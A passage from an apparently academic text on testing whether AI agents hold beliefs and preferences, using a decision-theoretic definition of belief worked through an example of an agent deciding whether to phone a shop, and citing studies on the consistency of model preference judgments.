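3. repeat this with any other possibilities that the agent takes seriously, such as the shop's having run out of bread;
4. measure its credence that the shop is open, which has to be above 1/2;
5. vary the cost of the call.

In the last step, if the agent has Nadia's credence of 0.95, it should ring when the call costs less than 0.10, which is the chance that the shop is closed (0.05) times the cost of a wasted trip (2). By the 2005 definition, it should therefore stop believing that the shop is open once the call costs less than 0.10.

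If the agent starts ringing at 0.20 instead, its credence might be 0.9, or it might mind a wasted trip twice as much as the score penalizes one. We don't need to know which for this part of the test, because the definition depends on whether the supposition changes the agent's choice, and we can observe that directly. We need the agent's credence only to check that it is above 1/2.

The agent must also have preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, for example about policies or animals, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. That is good evidence that the answers are orderly, but choosing an outcome in a questionnaire is different from working to bring it about. The paper's title refers to this difference.

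Models are less consistent when they judge other people's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge the preferences of people choosing flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single set of utilities could reproduce the judgments. An agent that shops for Nadia would have to rely on judgments like these unless it were given her utilities as numbers, which would be safer.

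Smolin and Wilder, Yamin and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues ask a model whether to test a patient, but not whether it would test her if it supposed that she was healthy, so they don't make the comparison that the definition requires. We could try to predict the second answer from Smolin and Wilder's formula by setting z close to 0. But this assumes that the model would suppose as a Bayesian does, and Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that this may depend on whether it can reason before it chooses.
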